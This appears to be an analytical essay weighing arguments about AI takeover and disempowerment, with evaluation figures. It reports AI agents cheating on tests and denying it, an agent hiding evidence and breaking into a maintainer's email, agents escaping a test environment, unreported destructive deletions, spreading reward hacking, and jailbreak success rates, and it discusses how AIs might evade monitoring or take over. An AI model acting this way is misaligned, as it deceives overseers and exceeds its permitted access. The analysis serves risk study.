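The most carefully stated of these arguments comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He pays less attention than some writers to recursive self-improvement and to one actor dominating the world. He makes six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
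2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
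6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The systems would seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent with the wrong objective might work against the people who want to stop it.

"Highly capable" here means better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. A system with patchy recall can meet that standard, and AI already meets it in parts of mathematics. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors in a footnote, but only to make it plausible that AI could eventually differ greatly from people in ability, and the six claims don't depend on the footnote.

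Carlsmith gave the claims probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two claims now look close to true. Setting both to 100% and keeping his other original numbers gives about 10%, so the argument now depends mainly on claims 3 to 5.

Claim 5 is the hardest to test. Its defenders often argue that because humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, they control the chimpanzees' fate. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and never controlled theirs. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people have a lot of control over how they build AI.

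### Training for high scores

Claim 3 is that good aims are hard to instil, and there is now some evidence about why. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. *Sock puppets* (Field 2026) reports that he and Hinton warned in November 2026 that this training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for actually helping.

A simple calculation shows when the two come apart. Suppose that a model can solve a task honestly with probability *h*. It can also cheat, and the grader catches a cheat with probability *c* and gives it no points. Cheating earns more on average whenever

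1 − *c* > *h*

A grader that catches 6% of cheats is good enough on an easy task with *h* = 95%, but it has to catch more than 80% on a hard task with *h* = 20%. Developers therefore need better graders as they train models on harder work. Penalizing detected cheats lowers the required detection rate, but it can also train a model to use the cheats that graders miss.

Christiano described a safety evaluation of a Claude agent by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). To complete its challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the project's maintainers got in the way, it hid evidence, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email. The agent needed no lasting ambition to act this way, because influence over people was useful for finishing its task. This broadly fits Carlsmith's argument.

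AISI also measured how often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks by going outside the task or breaking its rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the results for five models, with 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The models searched for published answers, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the test software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of them wouldn't admit cheating when asked. Reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

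In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

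| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

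The two tests differ too much to show a trend between July and December. The lowest figures also rest on very few events. With only one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and a single cheat would give a rate of 0.8%. Detection is also a problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or another model's judgement, both of which can be unreliable. The benchmark's tasks instead contain planted cheats that a program can detect automatically.

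Even so, cheating rates among current models range from under 1% to over 60%, which is good evidence that developers can reduce cheating a lot. This weakens claim 3, at least for today's agents. But even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that gave agents 10,000 such tasks a day would get about 80 cases of cheating a day. InternetUA also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

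Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and says it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports the three-year risk in that full-speed case as "something like a coin flip". The two estimates are roughly consistent, since a 21% risk each year compounds to about 50% over three years.

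These forecasts are far higher than Carlsmith's and cover a much shorter period, partly because Christiano also assumes about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, through a rapid intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts the explosion can therefore accept his point about scores and still estimate a much lower risk.

### Hundreds of millions of workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if human-level AI systems, for whatever reason, worked together to overthrow humanity. He thinks they could win without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them.

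His estimate assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and become more numerous still.

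The assumption about the computing power needed to run each agent was pessimistic, since a trillion-parameter model needs about a fiftieth of that amount to write at normal speed. But the number of agents also depends on the size of the training run. The computing power from Mistral's two months on 4,000 chips would run about 38,000 agents for a year at the rate in the coding-agent benchmark, about 1/8,000 of Karnofsky's figure. The largest developers have far more chips than Mistral, but hundreds of millions of leading-model agents is still closer to what all the world's new chips could support than to what one company could run.

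So the numbers are plausible for all AI systems together, and those systems would also work around the clock and write much faster than people. But Karnofsky's argument then depends on systems from different companies, doing different jobs, acting together against the people they work for. He says little about how they would do this, except that they could email each other.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. Instances with conflicting jobs sabotage one another, and teams with a single goal lose messages and leave problems for each other to fix. But bad behaviour can spread without any coordination. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had passed, 94% of them cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected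 the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If three agents who have not yet seen a cheat can read each agent's work, each cheat would lead to about 1.3 more, and the behaviour would keep spreading. This estimate is rough because some agents may have had several cheating neighbours. The rates Gray Swan measured on individual agents could therefore be much too low for agents that read each other's work.

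Copying a shortcut is very different from joining a revolt, but it does weaken the common reassurance that the world's many AI systems would keep each other in check. Suppose 1,000 agents monitor other agents, and each has a 1% chance of ignoring a serious problem. If their failures are independent, the chance that more than half ignore it is practically zero. If the agents share weights and all fail in the same situations, the chance that all of them ignore it is 1%.

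Karnofsky also thinks the AIs would need a base that people can't shut down, possibly underground. At 16 watts each for chips alone, a million agents need 16 megawatts, which somebody has to supply. His other suggestion, that the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do the company's work, avoids this problem. Whether they could keep this up depends on how well people monitor them, and AISI's results on undetected cheating aren't reassuring.

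### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebels. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Competition then favours whichever company or state relies least on slow and expensive humans. Each change makes the others easier, because economic power shapes politics and culture. Eventually, people might be unable to recover their influence.

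For this argument to hold, the machines only have to be cheap and good enough, and "good enough" can mean less accurate than a person. Suppose a person handles an insurance claim for $30 and gets 1% of claims wrong, while an agent does it for $1 and gets 3% wrong. If an error costs the insurer $500, the person costs $30 + $5 = $35 per claim and the agent costs $1 + $15 = $16. The insurer saves money by switching to the agent, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. The person is cheaper only when an error costs more than $1,450. If the customer bears most of the loss, the insurer may never notice that errors cost more than that.

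This can happen without people becoming poor. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay would return to its earlier level once the economy had grown by a third, which takes about two years at that rate. Workers as a group could be richer than before and still have a smaller share of what money can influence. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, so the economics alone doesn't make this outcome likely by 2030.

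*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams made up of both humans and AI assistants. If the assistants quietly steer what those teams produce, and the teams outcompete everyone else, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while people are still officially doing it.

Much of the argument depends on disempowerment being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing any realistic means to restore it, and points out that permanent disempowerment requires both. A government that uses agents to process benefits can go back to using people, as long as it still employs someone who knows how the system works.

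Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people who felt threatened by a technology have organised, gone on strike and changed the law. He expects such conflicts to start before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect. For example, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, whatever the state of its accounts. This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth and unopposed decline, but a weaker one to the mechanism itself, since strikes work by withholding labour and in Kulveit's scenario employers no longer need it.

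### Misuse and accidents

A criminal who uses an AI supplies the hostile aim, so the AI needs no goals of its own. It also doesn't need to run the whole plan, since the criminal can check its work and start again. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest test of breaking into a company network. The designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary users wouldn't get the same help.

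Those safeguards are trained behaviour and are no more exact than the model's arithmetic. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts with Astra and 11 with Neon. In practice they aren't independent, and companies can ban accounts that keep trying. Gray Swan's public competitions also suggest that some people are better at this than others. Participants broke through in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but nearly three quarters of participants never succeeded.

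Unreliable answers can protect people here, because a novice may waste months on a confident false answer. An expert is more likely to spot the error, so invented facts probably hinder the least dangerous users most.

In accidents, the danger comes from agents' errors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. About 17% involve destructive actions and 3.4% describe severe harm. Users wrote the reports, a language model sorted them and nobody verified the events, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such accidents are. The reports do show that agents can do serious damage without meaning any harm. Agents can also invent package names, which attackers can then register, so an innocent mistake can lead to a deliberate attack.

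Accidents can increase even as models improve. If the error rate falls tenfold but people use agents for twenty times as many tasks, errors double. People may also stop checking. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a reviewer catches 95% of the errors, so 0.5% of the answers are still wrong after review. If a better model gets 1% wrong and the company drops the review, twice as many errors get through.

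### What mistakes do to a hostile plan

A plan's weak points are the steps the agent can't retry. Suppose a plan has ten steps that the agent can retry freely and three that it can attempt only once. Even if it fails half the time on each of the ten, it will eventually get through them all. If each of the three works 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 51% of the time. Raising the success rate on those three steps to 95% lifts the total to 86%, while raising it on the other ten only saves time.

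Defenders partly control how many steps an agent can retry. For example, a system that locks after one wrong password allows only one attempt. An agent can partly make up for this by rehearsing in a simulation, and Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become very hard to compete with. But nobody can simulate a particular government's response to a crisis very accurately, so some steps will probably remain untested until the agent attempts them for real.

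Failures also give warnings. If a plan has a 1% chance of working each time, it fails 99 times on average before it succeeds. If one failure in ten becomes public, people get about ten warnings. An unreliable AI that is overconfident, as many models are about facts, would also tend to act too early. These warnings help only if people respond to them. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's newest models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's test, so the company may have learned from the incident, but it did not stop the release of more capable models.

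Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. To act this way, AIs would have to recognize when they had such a chance and be patient enough to wait for it. Agents that start each task from the same weights and carry over only their notes from week to week are poorly suited to waiting together in secret.

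### Reassurances that also disappear

The strong premises made AI sound frightening, but they also reassured some people. If a machine followed instructions exactly, it would never break a well-worded prohibition, and if its mind were a readable program, engineers could look up its goals.

| Strong premise | Fear it supports | Hope it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | A long plan without a slip | A rule that the machine never breaks |
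| Readable, editable mind | Rapid self-improvement | Inspecting its goals, or proving that an update keeps them |
| Perfect memory | Knowing everything | A truthful account of what it did and why |
| Copies with one aim | A united army | Testing one copy to learn how a whole team will behave |

Both right-hand columns have less support for neural networks. When AISI's models cheated, they often denied it immediately afterward. Forbidding cheating in the prompt makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out. A proof checker can't help until someone specifies exactly what "don't harm people" requires.

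Developers are left with statistical assurance. They can measure how often an agent misbehaves, restrict what it can reach and keep records of what it does. Engineers manage other unreliable systems in the same way, but a model trained against a particular test, unlike a faulty part under inspection, may develop a new way to fail in response.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They want to reform such institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

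They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, it counts against Carlsmith's fifth claim, since politics and persuasion are among the most open-ended tasks. The gap protects less against misuse, because a hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

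The view grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They described a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

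Some critics reply that the most cautious users don't determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may wait ten years while millions of people and thousands of small companies start using a new model in its first week, with little testing. The sepsis example partly supports both sides, since hospitals did install a tool that didn't work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the essay is false.

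Christiano's scenario is a more serious challenge because an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory doesn't depend on hospitals or ministries adopting AI, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay it. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably answer that such an AI still has to act in the world, where factories, armies and courts work at their own pace. That answer is convincing for curing diseases but less so for sabotage, which doesn't require approval.

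Slow adoption gives people more time to respond to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it doesn't remove that danger, because their argument doesn't depend on rapid change. A sudden change that everybody notices may even be easier to reverse than one that takes thirty years. But thirty years is also long enough for the strikes, lawsuits and elections that Jedlička describes.

### Whether the weaknesses will last

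How reassuring today's errors are depends on how long they will last, and the trends differ from one weakness to another. During 2026, models became much better at finding a passage in a very long text. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer Astra models on its hardest network, but names only the Astra models as having solved it. Developers can easily measure these weaknesses, which are disappearing quickly.

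Other weaknesses have barely changed. Commercial models invent software package names almost as often as they did in 2024, and newer models recall no more facts than older models of the same size. Teamwork has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Some newer models are better at settling conflicts, but others fall further behind a single agent when they work as a team than older models did.

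A forecast is therefore risky if it assumes that agents will stay bad at long tasks or that all their weaknesses will disappear at the same rate. Carlsmith's argument gets stronger as agents get better at planning, and Karnofsky's gets stronger as they get better at working together. Kulveit's argument hardly changes, because agents are already cheap and good enough for much office work.

Developers also have commercial reasons to remove some of the weaknesses that make agents easier to supervise. For example, customers would pay for an agent that learned on the job and remembered last month's work without searching its notes, but its memories would then be stored in weights that nobody can read.
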